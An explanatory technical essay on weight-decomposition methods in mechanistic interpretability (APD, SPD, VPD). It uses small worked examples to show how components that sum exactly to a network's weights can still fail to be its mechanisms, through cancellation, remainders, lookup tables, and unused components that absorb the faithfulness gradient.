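# Why components that sum to a network's weights need not be its mechanisms

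## What a weight decomposition is and what faithfulness demands of it

A trained neural network consists mostly of a long list of numbers, its weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internals to work out how it turns inputs into outputs. Weight decomposition, which the papers call "parameter decomposition", is one of the field's newer methods. It writes the trained weights as a sum of components, in the hope that each component is one mechanism, meaning a part of the computation that the network uses on some inputs and not on others. The faithfulness constraint requires the components to add up to the original weights.

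The method has three versions: attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, January 2025), stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, June 2025) and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, April 2026). Largely the same researchers built all three, first at Apollo Research and later at Goodfire.

### One vector, many matrices

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers (the activations), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's weights are therefore a set of matrices, $W^1, \dots, W^L$. We can also write all their entries in a single column, which gives one vector $\theta^*$ with $N$ entries, where $N$ may be in the millions. The vector form is convenient because vectors of equal length can be added and subtracted.

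A component $P_c$ is a vector with one entry for every weight in the network. Most of the entries may be zero, and the nonzero ones may sit in several layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which introduced APD, gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that hold this fact might belong to neurons scattered over several layers, but the paper argues that a single vector captures them. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, while deleting the vector from the weights doesn't change the output on any other input.

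The argument for looking for mechanisms among such vectors has two parts. First, training works in the same space, since gradient descent builds up whatever the network has learned by adding small changes to the weights. Second, the full vector $\theta^*$ does everything the network does and the zero vector does nothing, so a mechanism ought to lie somewhere in between.

A network already has neurons, layers, and attention heads (the units with which a language model moves information between positions in the text) as ready-made parts. Braun and colleagues grant that a neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate, but they object that it is far too long, that a single neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations, and that a single computation often spreads over many neurons, heads or layers. One of their test networks also approximates 100 functions with 50 neurons, so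 no scheme with one neuron per function can describe it. The case against neurons is not quite settled, though, because *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), the VPD paper, cites work arguing that neurons are a more economical unit than people had thought.

### The constraint and its loss

In symbols, the faithfulness constraint is

$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c .$$

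The components start out wrong, and training adjusts them to bring down a loss, a number that measures how badly they break the rule. APD takes the difference between the original weights and the sum of the components, entry by entry, and adds up the squares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \theta^*_i - \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_{c,i} \Big)^2 .$$

This is zero exactly when every weight comes out right. (APD and SPD leave out the biases, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying, and treat them as one extra component that is always on.)

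Components of this size are expensive, since each takes as much memory as the network itself. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, therefore cut each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, which they call subcomponents. A rank-one matrix is the outer product of two vectors, $\vec{U}\vec{V}^\top$. It measures how much of the direction $\vec{V}$ is present in the incoming activations and writes that amount in the direction $\vec{U}$, and it can do nothing else. The saving is large: a matrix of 768 by 3,072 has about 2.4 million entries, whereas a subcomponent of it takes 3,840 numbers to specify. The constraint and the loss keep their form:

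$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} \vec{U}^l_c (\vec{V}^l_c)^\top, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{i,j} \Big( W^l_{i,j} - \sum_{c=1}^{C} U^l_{i,c} V^l_{c,j} \Big)^2 .$$

A mechanism may have a rank greater than one or span more than one layer. Several subcomponents that are active together then make up one component.

A tiny example will help with this and with what follows. Take a network with a single weight matrix and no nonlinearity, with three inputs and two outputs:

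$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose that usually only one of the three inputs is non-zero. We can split $W$ into three subcomponents, $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and $Z_3$, each of which keeps one column of $W$ and has zeros elsewhere. Each has rank one, and they sum to $W$, so the decomposition is faithful. There are three subcomponents even though $W$ has only rank two. SPD and VPD are both designed to allow this, because networks seem able to pack more mechanisms into a matrix than it has dimensions, a phenomenon called superposition.

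### Few components, simple components

Faithfulness is a condition on all the components together. Two further properties concern what happens on a single input $x$.

Minimality is the aim that the network should need as few components as possible on any one input. In its ideal form the quantity to bring down is a plain count,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \lVert A_c(x) \rVert_0 ,$$

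where $A_c(x)$ is the effect of component $c$ on the output for input $x$, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ is 1 if that effect is non-zero and 0 if it isn't. In the example, the input $(1,0,0)$ needs only $Z_1$. Singular value decomposition, the textbook way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, would cut $W$ into two pieces that also sum to it, but this input would need both of them. Minimality favours the columns.

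Simplicity is the aim that each component should contain as little machinery as possible. Without it, as Bushnaq and colleagues remark in the VPD paper, one could declare the whole network to be a single component and stop there. The ideal measure adds up the ranks of the matrices in the components in use:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} s_c(x) \sum_{l=1}^{L} \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l}) ,$$

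with $s_c(x)$ equal to 1 for a component in use and 0 for the rest.

Both formulas come from the minimum description length principle, by which the best description of some data is the shortest. Describing what the network does on an input takes $\log_2 C$ bits to name each component in use, plus $\alpha$ bits for every rank those components contain. The researcher chooses $\alpha$, which sets how finely the method divides the network. At $\alpha = 0$ everything merges back into the original network, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, every component shrinks to rank one.

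### Ablation, masks and causal importance

All of this depends on knowing whether the network needs a component on a given input. Ablation tests this by removing the component, running the network again, and checking whether the output changes. To allow partial removal, each component $P_c$ is multiplied by a mask $m_c$ between 0 (fully removed) and 1 (fully kept), and the test run uses the weights $\sum_c m_c P_c$ in place of the original ones.

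In the example, the masked network turns the input $(1,0,0)$ into

$$(m_1 Z_1 + m_2 Z_2 + m_3 Z_3)\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} m_1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the original output is $(1, 0)$. The first mask has to stay at 1. The other two can take any value whatever, because their columns only ever get multiplied by zero.

Causal importance puts this into a number. Each subcomponent has, on each input, a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1, which sets how far one may remove it without changing the output. Here $g_1 = 1$ and $g_2 = g_3 = 0$. On the input $(1,0,1)$ the third subcomponent matters too, and $g_3$ rises to 1. The importance acts as a floor for the mask:

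$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c , \qquad r_c \in [0,1].$$

With $g_c = 1$, the mask can only be 1. With $g_c = 0$, it can be anything from 0 to 1, and with $g_c = 0.4$, anything from 0.4 to 1. A method is free to choose the numbers $r_c$, and how it chooses them matters a great deal.

### The three methods

APD works with whole components and uses no learned importances. It estimates the effect of each component from gradients, that is, from how fast each of the $d$ outputs $f_o$ changes as one nudges the weights:

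$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{ \frac{1}{d} \sum_{o=1}^{d} \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f_o(x, \theta^*)}{\partial \theta_i} P_{c,i} \Big)^2 } .$$

For the input $(1,0,0)$ in the example, this gives about 0.71 for $Z_1$ and 0 for the others, which is the right ranking. APD then sums the $k$ components with the highest attributions, runs the network with only those, and trains them to reproduce the original output. In practice it selects the top $k$ over a batch of inputs, so the number can vary from one input to the next. APD uses the distance between the two outputs as its minimality loss because a plain count has no useful gradient. For the same reason, it replaces the rank with a sum of powers of the singular values, which tends to push small ones to zero. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}$.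 APD's weaknesses include its memory use, the need to guess $k$ in advance, and its reliance on gradients, which can be misleading. For instance, when an attention head already attends almost entirely to one position, gradients can make an important component appear inactive.

SPD drops both the gradients and the top $k$. It gives each subcomponent a very small neural network of its own, which receives one number, the amount of the direction $\vec{V}$ in the current activations, and predicts the causal importance. The free numbers $r_c$ are then random, uniform between 0 and 1, and SPD trains the masked network to give the same output as the original. Bushnaq and colleagues reason in the SPD paper that this checks every combination of removals with some probability. Left to itself, the training could win trivially by predicting an importance of 1 for everything, so that nothing ever gets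 removed. A penalty $\sum |g_c(x)|^p$ on the importances prevents this, and takes over the role of minimality. Simplicity needs no term of its own because the pieces already have rank one. That makes four losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random masks}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random masks, one layer at a time}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} .$$

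VPD keeps the random masks and adds adversarial ones. For these, a second optimiser searches for the values of $r_c$ that damage the output most, and the subcomponents have to hold up under that too. The importances now come from a single large network, which looks at the activations in all the layers at once. VPD also handles the sum differently. It defines one extra component for each matrix, the remainder, as the original matrix minus all its subcomponents:

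$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c \vec{U}^l_c (\vec{V}^l_c)^\top .$$

With the remainder included, the total is right by definition, whatever the subcomponents look like. The remainder's causal importance is fixed at 0, so the network has to work without it, and a squared-error penalty keeps it small. This penalty is the old faithfulness loss under a new name. The last addition is a frequency penalty, which charges more for one subcomponent that matters half of the time than for two that each matter a quarter of the time, because Bushnaq and colleagues found that even a rank-one piece could serve two unrelated purposes. The full loss is

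$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPD}} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial masks}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random masks}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\text{remainder}} .$$

### Three meanings of "faithful"

The word "faithful" does a lot of work in this literature, and it has at least three meanings.

Parameter faithfulness means the same weights: the components sum to $\theta^*$. This is all that the faithfulness constraint demands.

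Behavioural faithfulness means producing the same outputs as the original network. Braun and colleagues distinguish it from the first meaning in a footnote. If the components sum to the original weights, then together they are the original network and must behave like it. The reverse doesn't hold, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weight vector but leaves the outputs exactly the same. Matching the weights is therefore a stricter requirement than matching the outputs.

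Mechanistic faithfulness means performing the same computation as the original network, not only producing the same outputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, illustrates the difference with sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by quite different steps. He is concerned that transcoders, simpler stand-ins that researchers train to imitate parts of a network, may likewise match its outputs through a different computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes this failure in a toy network with a known circuit of several successive steps. The transcoders matched the network's behaviour but replaced that circuit with a sum of one-step circuits.

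Weight decomposition seems much safer in this respect. Its components are made of the network's own weights and run through the network's own nonlinearities, so it is not obvious how they could implement an algorithm the network doesn't use. Braun and colleagues write that faithfulness "ensures that the decomposition reflects the parameters of and computations implemented by the network".

The first half of that claim is true by definition. The second half is a claim about mechanisms, and it is much less clear where it comes from. The sum describes the network with every component switched on. But the explanation that a decomposition offers for any one input uses only a few components with the rest switched off, and the constraint has no term for that case. (In fairness, the same paper rests its case for having found mechanisms on all three properties together, and its appendix adds a stricter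 condition on removals.)

Later work no longer relies on the sum in this way. The VPD paper lists "parameter-faithful" and "mechanistically faithful" as separate properties, and tests the second by requiring that every subset of components that includes the causally important ones reproduce the output. This is still a test of outputs, though on a great many altered copies of the network, and Bushnaq and colleagues add that one must first accept that real networks have true mechanisms. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) likewise has four requirements, two of which are that the pieces sum correctly and that inactive pieces can be freely removed. Listing both would be unnecessary if the first guaranteed the second.

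## Why a correct sum leaves the components undetermined

The faithfulness constraint gives one equation per weight, but the components contain far more numbers than there are weights, so many different sets of components sum to exactly the same network. Minimality and simplicity don't always pick out the right set. The APD and VPD papers each describe a way to construct components that sum correctly and appear minimal and simple on every input, yet are unrelated to how the network computes.

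### Counting the free numbers

In APD, $C$ components with $N$ entries each have $CN$ entries in total. Requiring the components to sum to the network's weights fixes $N$ of these entries, so $(C-1)N$ remain free. For the small network with three inputs and two outputs, three components have 18 entries and the constraint fixes six, leaving 12 free.

To use this freedom, fill the first $C-1$ components with any numbers at all, random ones if you wish, and set the last component to the original weights minus the rest. The sum comes out right. More generally, any faithful set turns into another faithful set if we add a vector $D_c$ to each component, as long as these vectors add up to zero:

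$$P_c \;\to\; P_c + D_c , \qquad \sum_{c=1}^{C} D_c = 0 .$$

The faithfulness loss is zero before and after the change. Its gradient is also zero, so this term does not move training from a wrong set of components towards the right one.

Rank-one pieces leave less room, since a piece of an $m \times n$ matrix takes only $m+n$ numbers, but there is still plenty. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues decompose 24 matrices of a small language model, which together contain about 28 million weights. They start with 38,912 subcomponents. Multiplying out the sizes gives about 121 million numbers to satisfy 28 million equations. (The surplus is uneven. Each query matrix, which helps to set where an attention head looks, measures 768 by 768 and gets only 512 pieces. Those can't add up to a matrix of rank above 512, so VPD's remainder has to supply whatever is missing.)

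There is a neat way to write down some of this freedom. Put the vectors $\vec{U}_c$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$, and the vectors $\vec{V}_c$ as the columns of $V$, so that the sum of all the pieces is $UV^\top$. For any invertible $C \times C$ matrix $L$,

$$(UL)(L^{-1}V^\top) = U\,(LL^{-1})\,V^\top = UV^\top .$$

If $L$ is diagonal, it rescales each $\vec{U}_c$ and rescales the matching $\vec{V}_c$ by the inverse factor, so the components are unchanged. If $L$ only permutes the columns, the components are the same but in a different order. In general, though, $L$ changes the components without changing their sum.

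Statisticians know this ambiguity well. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, removes it by convention, requiring the columns of $V$ to be orthonormal and those of $U$ to be orthogonal and sorted by length, which amounts to using the singular value decomposition. This is sensible for someone who needs one definite answer, but the convention has no particular connection to mechanisms. The singular value decomposition already failed on the earlier small network, where an input that needed one column ended up needing two pieces.

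### Two ways to split the identity matrix

The smallest example has two inputs, two outputs and the identity matrix as its weights, followed by a ReLU. Here are two ways to write the identity as a sum of two rank-one pieces. The axis version is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{A_1} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{A_2},$$

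and the diagonal version, whose pieces lie along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{B_1} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{B_2}.$$

The matrix $L = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$, which is its own inverse, turns one version into the other. Both have a faithfulness loss of exactly zero. Now feed in $(1,0)$, for which the network's output is $(1,0)$, and remove one piece at a time:

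| Pieces kept | Axis version | Diagonal version |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| Only $A_1$ or $B_1$ | $(1,0)$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ |
| Only $A_2$ or $B_2$ | $(0,0)$ | $(\tfrac12,0)$ |

For this input, the axis version needs only one piece, because removing $A_2$ leaves the output unchanged. The diagonal version needs both, because $B_1$ adds an unwanted $\tfrac12$ to the second output and $B_2$, which contributes $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ before the ReLU, cancels it.

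We can rotate the axes by any angle and the pieces still sum to the identity. At 10 degrees, however, keeping only the main piece gives $(0.97, 0.17)$ where the network gives $(1,0)$. The faithfulness loss is the same at every angle, so it doesn't determine the axes. The singular value convention doesn't determine them either, because both singular values of the identity equal 1 and any pair of perpendicular directions satisfies the convention.

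Whether the axis version is the correct one depends on the inputs. On $(1,1)$, the diagonal version needs only $B_1$, because $B_2$ maps this input to zero, whereas the axis version needs both of its pieces. On $(1,-1)$, each version needs only one piece. The diagonal version uses $B_2$, and the axis version uses $A_1$, because the ReLU discards the $-1$ that $A_2$ would have contributed. If a network received only these two inputs, the diagonal version would describe it with fewer pieces per input on average.

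Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, make the same point about weight matrices in general. A matrix usually has many decompositions, and the weights alone don't determine which pieces correspond to mechanisms the model uses on activations that occur in practice. Their method pairs each rank-one piece with a feature of the activations, so that the piece is active exactly when the feature is present. They train the active pieces to reproduce the output of that one matrix on real text. They leave out VPD's parameter and ablation losses, having found that adding them had mixed or negative effects. In their method, the data narrow down the pieces, and no loss term requires the pieces to sum to the matrix.

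### Cancellation

One kind of freedom deserves a closer look, because it recurs in everything that follows. Start from a faithful decomposition, choose any vector $D$, add it to one component and subtract it from another:

$$P_1' = P_1 + D, \qquad P_2' = P_2 - D .$$

With masks $m_1$ and $m_2$ on the two components, the test run uses

$$m_1 P_1' + m_2 P_2' = m_1 P_1 + m_2 P_2 + (m_1 - m_2)\,D .$$

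The last term disappears whenever the two masks are equal, for example when both are 1, both are 0 or both are 0.3. Removing only the second component leaves an extra $D$ in the network's weights, and removing only the first leaves an extra $-D$. Since $D$ was arbitrary, the damage can be as large as one likes.

For a concrete case, pad the axis version of the identity with two further pieces, $D$ and $-D$, where

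$$D = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The piece $D$ adds five times the first input to the second output. On the input $(1,0)$, the network outputs $(1,0)$ whether $D$ and $-D$ are both present or both removed. Removing only $-D$ changes the output to $(1,5)$. Removing only $D$ leaves the second neuron with an input of $-5$, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output stays at $(1,0)$. Someone who tested only this last removal would conclude that $D$ has no effect.

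Whether $D$ and $-D$ count as causally important on this input depends on the test. A lenient test removes all the supposedly unimportant components together and checks the output once. The pair passes this test, so both components count as unimportant. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues instead treat two components as important if they can be removed together but not separately. The two masks range over a square, and the lenient test checks only one corner of it. The output stays the same along the line $m_1 = m_2$ but may change away from it.

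### Expert networks and a remainder

The APD paper's construction uses large-scale cancellation. Braun and colleagues include it in an appendix as a warning about what their definition would allow without a further condition.

Take a target network $\theta^*$ that can do, say, 127 different tasks. Train 127 new networks of the same shape, one for each task. These experts may start from different random weights and arrive at quite different algorithms from the ones in $\theta^*$; all that matters is that each gives the right answers on its own task. Call their weight vectors $P_1, \dots, P_{127}$. Then define one last component as the remainder,

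$$P_{128} = \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{127} P_c .$$

For any input, declare the expert for that task active and everything else inactive.

Faithfulness holds exactly, by the definition of $P_{128}$. The fake decomposition also does very well on minimality, because a single component reproduces the target's output on every input. If the real network uses four mechanisms at a time, the fake decomposition is more minimal than the true one.

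The last criterion is simplicity. The remainder is the original network minus 127 unrelated ones, so it generally has full rank in every matrix, and its weights may be much larger than the target's. But APD's simplicity penalty counts only active components, and the remainder is inactive on every input, so its contribution to the penalty is always multiplied by zero.

The experts themselves do have to pay, so simplicity isn't powerless. We can work out how much it demands. Let the real mechanisms in use on an input number $k$, with total rank $r$, and let the expert have total rank $r'$. By the description-length formula behind APD, the real description costs $k \log_2 C + \alpha r$ bits and the fake one $\log_2 C + \alpha r'$ bits. (Both decompositions have the same number of components here, for ease of comparison.) The fake one is shorter whenever

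$$\alpha\,(r' - r) < (k-1)\log_2 C .$$

With $C = 128$, $k = 4$ and $\alpha = 4$, the right-hand side is 21 bits, so an expert gives the shorter description as long as its rank exceeds the combined rank of the four real mechanisms by no more than five.

APD's formula allows this because it doesn't count the bits needed to describe the components themselves, apart from the slow growth of $\log_2 C$. The usual two-part version of minimum description length counts the codebook along with the messages, so 127 complete extra networks would make the total description far longer.

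### One component per data point

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a decomposition has a separate low-rank component $\theta_x$ for every data point $x$. This component has causal importance 1 on $x$ and 0 on all other inputs, and its entries are chosen so that $f(x, \theta_x)$ equals the original output. Such a decomposition is a lookup table of the training data, and they remark that one could build it without looking inside the target model. It wouldn't generalise to new data, and it would explain nothing about how the model computes its outputs.

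Can a low-rank component really do this in a deep network? It can, and with rank one in each matrix. Record the activation vector $a^l$ that enters each matrix $W^l$ when the target processes $x$, and let the component have

$$\theta_x^l = \frac{(W^l a^l)(a^l)^\top}{\lVert a^l \rVert^2}$$

in that place. Fed with $a^l$, this matrix returns exactly $W^l a^l$. The next layer then receives what it would have received in the original network, and so on up to the output. This variant does look inside the target, and it exposes a further gap. For some of their experiments, Braun and colleagues add a term that also matches hidden activations, because components might otherwise produce the right outputs through different computations. The lookup table just described reproduces every hidden activation perfectly, so that term wouldn't exclude it.

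The $2 \times 2$ network shows all of this in miniature. Let the data consist of three points, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The recipe gives the components $A_1$, $A_2$ and $B_1$, each of rank one. They sum to the identity plus $B_1$, so the remainder has to be $-B_1$:

$$A_1 + A_2 + B_1 + (-B_1) = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The lookup table is exactly faithful and uses one component per data point. The axis version on its own needs two on $(1,1)$, so it averages $4/3$ and is less minimal. The lookup table takes $2 + \alpha$ bits per data point, because it has four components to choose from, while the axis version takes $\tfrac43(1+\alpha)$. The lookup table therefore takes fewer bits when $\alpha$ exceeds 2.

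VPD's frequency penalty makes the problem worse by favoring a lookup table of single-use subcomponents over one general-purpose subcomponent. For a subcomponent that is fully important on $s$ data points in a batch, the penalty is proportional to $s\log_2(1+s)$. A general-purpose subcomponent that matters on 1,000 points contributes about 9,970, while a thousand single-use subcomponents contribute 1 each, or 1,000 in total.

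VPD also puts a squared-error penalty on its remainder $\Delta^l$, which would be large if the leftover weights went there. A footnote in the VPD paper describes how to avoid this penalty by adding an ordinary component equal to the leftover weights and giving it causal importance 0 on every data point. The remainder is then zero, and the new component incurs no importance or frequency penalty because both are sums of importances.

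The construction relies on cancellation, which removing one idle piece without the other reveals. On the input $(1,0)$, the two idle pieces $B_1$ and $-B_1$ contribute $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. Removing both leaves the output correct, but removing only $-B_1$ gives $(1.5, 0.5)$, and removing only $B_1$ gives $(0.5, 0)$. Requiring unused components to be removable in any combination would therefore exclude this decomposition, and both papers adopt such a requirement for that reason.

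The realistic danger is a partial lookup table, in which one general mechanism breaks up into several specialised pieces that each memorise part of its behaviour, while components that no input needs make up the difference in the sum. Faithfulness, minimality and simplicity together don't prevent this. A literal lookup table was impossible in the main VPD run, which covered about 13 billion token positions (400,000 steps of 64 texts, each 512 tokens long) with only 38,912 subcomponents. Braun and colleagues suspect that the number of components has a ceiling anyway, somewhere below the number of weights. Training also need not find a bad solution just because one exists.

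### Would APD notice the remainder?

In the constructions so far, the remainder is inactive by assumption. APD instead selects active components by their gradient attributions, and it might well select a large remainder. The remainder would then have to help reproduce the output, and the simplicity penalty would apply to its full rank.

This nearly happens in the miniature lookup table. On the input $(1,1)$ both neurons are on, and APD's formula gives an attribution of 0.71 to each of $A_1$ and $A_2$ and 1 to $B_1$. The remainder $-B_1$ also gets 1, because the formula squares the effects, which drops their sign, so it ties with $B_1$ for the highest attribution. If APD picked the remainder and ran the network with it alone, the output would be $(0,0)$ instead of the original $(1,1)$, and the minimality loss would be large. The attribution step therefore gives some protection that the three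 properties, as stated, do not.

Splitting the remainder into ten equal parts is enough to get past this, however. The sum stays the same, but each part has an attribution of 0.1 on this input, so $B_1$ clearly has the highest attribution. On $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the top components are $A_1$ and $A_2$, as they should be. If APD picks the top component for each input separately, all ten parts stay inactive throughout and incur no penalty.

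First-order attributions can also miss a remainder that is a single component. They measure the slope of the output at the original weights, which can be almost zero even when removing the component would change the output a great deal. Braun and colleagues give the example of an attention head already fixed on one position. Suppose such a head chooses between two positions whose scores differ by 10, and the remainder supplies the entire difference. The favoured position gets 0.99995 of the attention, but would get 0.5 without the remainder. The slope is about 0.000045 per unit of score, so the first-order estimate of the change is 0.00045, which is too small by a factor of about a thousand.

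A neuron that is off can hide a cancelling pair in the same way. Suppose one component contributes $+4$ to its input and the remainder contributes $-5$. The total is $-1$, so the ReLU outputs 0 with a slope of exactly zero, and both components get zero attribution through this neuron. Without the remainder, the neuron would output 4.

If a method doesn't penalize the remainder, the remainder can also absorb real parts of the network. When a network does the same job twice and either copy would suffice, searching for the fewest components favors describing one copy and leaving the other in the remainder. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* tests for this by comparing two ablations of the same component. One removes it from the described circuit alone, and the other removes it from the full model, with the inactive components and VPD's remainders switched on.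 If removing a component badly hurts the circuit but barely affects the full model, that component probably has a backup outside the circuit. In a toy model with built-in redundancy, many of the attention subcomponents had backups in the remainders that the decomposition had missed. The evidence for language models is weaker. A decomposition aimed at CSS code showed preliminary signs of missing some redundant mechanisms in this way, while one aimed at the Python libraries numpy and pandas appeared to capture all the relevant computation.

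## How unused components take up the faithfulness gradient

Whether training is likely to reach one of these bad decompositions depends on how the faithfulness loss affects each component, especially components that no input needs.

### The same push for every component

Write $E$ for whatever the components still miss, entry by entry:

$$E = \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c , \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}}{\partial P_{c,i}} = -2E_i .$$

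The index $c$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the derivative, so every component gets the same gradient, whether or not the network uses it. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ adds $2\eta E$ to each component, so each supplies $1/C$ of the total correction. For a network with 40 mechanisms, Braun and colleagues trained 50 components and expected ten to die. If the faithfulness loss acted alone, those ten spare components would supply a fifth of every correction.

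APD's other two losses act only on the components it selects for an input, so a component it never selects gets a gradient only from the faithfulness loss. That gradient is $-2E$. Training can converge only where all gradients are zero, so $E$ must be zero and the components must sum exactly to the network's weights.

One unused component of full size is enough to bring $E$ to zero, which makes the faithfulness gradient zero for all the used components too. They then settle where the output loss and the simplicity penalty balance, exactly as they would without a faithfulness loss.

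Rank-one subcomponents complicate this a little. Let $E$ now be the error in a single weight matrix, $E = W - \sum_c \vec{U}_c\vec{V}_c^\top$. With the normalisation of the SPD loss, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}}{\partial \vec{U}_c} = -\frac{2}{N}\, E\,\vec{V}_c , \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}}{\partial \vec{V}_c} = -\frac{2}{N}\, E^\top \vec{U}_c .$$

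The causal importance still doesn't appear, but the subcomponent's own vectors do, so a piece takes up only errors that it overlaps with. Go back to the axis version of the identity matrix and suppose that $A_1$ is 10% too small, which leaves an error of 0.1 in the top left corner. The piece $A_2$ has both its vectors along the second axis, so both products are zero and $A_2$ stays put. An idle piece with randomly chosen vectors would overlap with the error and start to grow into the gap. (As whole components, $A_1$ and $A_2$ would both have received the same push in that corner.)

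A piece whose two vectors are both zero gets no gradient either, and one with very short vectors gets very little. This gives some protection under plain gradient descent, but less in practice, because the published experiments use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each gradient by its recent typical size, so a small but persistent gradient still produces steps of normal length. APD's components behave much the same way, since Braun and colleagues store each one as a sum of outer products for efficiency. If there are enough idle pieces for their vectors $\vec{V}_c$ to span the input space, then $E\vec{V}_c = 0$ for all of them again forces $E$ to be zero.

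### A network with one weight

A constructed example shows the effect in numbers. The target network has a single weight, equal to 1, and always receives the input 1. Its decomposition has two components, $a$, which is active, and $b$, which is unused. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(a,b) = (a-1)^2 + \lambda a + (1-a-b)^2 , \qquad \lambda = 0.2 .$$

The first term compares the output of the active component with the original output. The second is the simplicity penalty, which for a single positive weight equals the weight if we take the power in APD's penalty to be 1. The third is the faithfulness term, the only one that contains $b$.

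Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $a + b = 1$. The third term then drops out of the derivative with respect to $a$, which leaves $2(a-1) + \lambda = 0$. The minimum is $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, with a loss of 0.19. The decomposition we want, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, has a loss of 0.2. So the sum is exact at the minimum, but the component meant to be the mechanism is 10% too small.

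Without $b$, the faithfulness term acts on $a$ alone. The condition becomes $4(a-1) + \lambda = 0$, and the minimum moves to $a = 0.95$. Here $a$ shrinks half as much as it does with $b$, but the sum now misses its target by 0.05. Adding the unused component therefore lowers the faithfulness loss but makes $a$ a less accurate copy of the mechanism.

The unused component also takes up weight early in training, before shrinkage plays a role. If gradient descent starts at $a = b = 0$ with a step size of 0.1, then after four steps $a$ is 0.716 and $b$ is 0.318, so the sum has already overshot 1. After that, $b$ slowly falls as $a$ climbs towards 0.9. If training stopped after those four steps, the sum would be off by only 3%, which would hide an error of 28% in the mechanism.

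Most mechanisms are active on only a small share of inputs, and for those the difference is much larger. Let $a$ be active on a fraction $f$ of the inputs. The output loss and the simplicity penalty then count only $f$ times as much on average, whereas faithfulness applies at every step. Without $b$, the minimum is at

$$a = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2(1 + 1/f)} .$$

| Share of inputs on which $a$ is active | $a$ without $b$ | $a$ with $b$ | $b$ |
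|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Without an unused component, a rare mechanism would stay within 0.1% of its proper size, because faithfulness dominates. With an unused component present, the mechanism shrinks by the full 10%. Increasing the faithfulness loss's coefficient has the same effect as making $f$ smaller, in that it moves $a$ towards 1 when $b$ is absent but doesn't change $a$ when $b$ is present.

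APD's selection step wouldn't catch this. The gradient attributions are 0.9 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, so if APD selects one component, it selects $a$. Removing $b$ from the full network would lower the output from 1 to 0.9, but APD never runs that test.

### Shrinkage in APD

Something similar turns up in real APD runs. Braun and colleagues tested the method on a toy model of superposition, a small network that squeezes its inputs through a narrower layer and then tries to restore them. Each column of its weight matrix $W$ serves one input, and these columns are the mechanisms that APD should find. For each column, they picked the component that matched its direction best and compared the lengths:

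| Network | Similarity of direction, APD | Length ratio, APD | Length ratio, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.010 |

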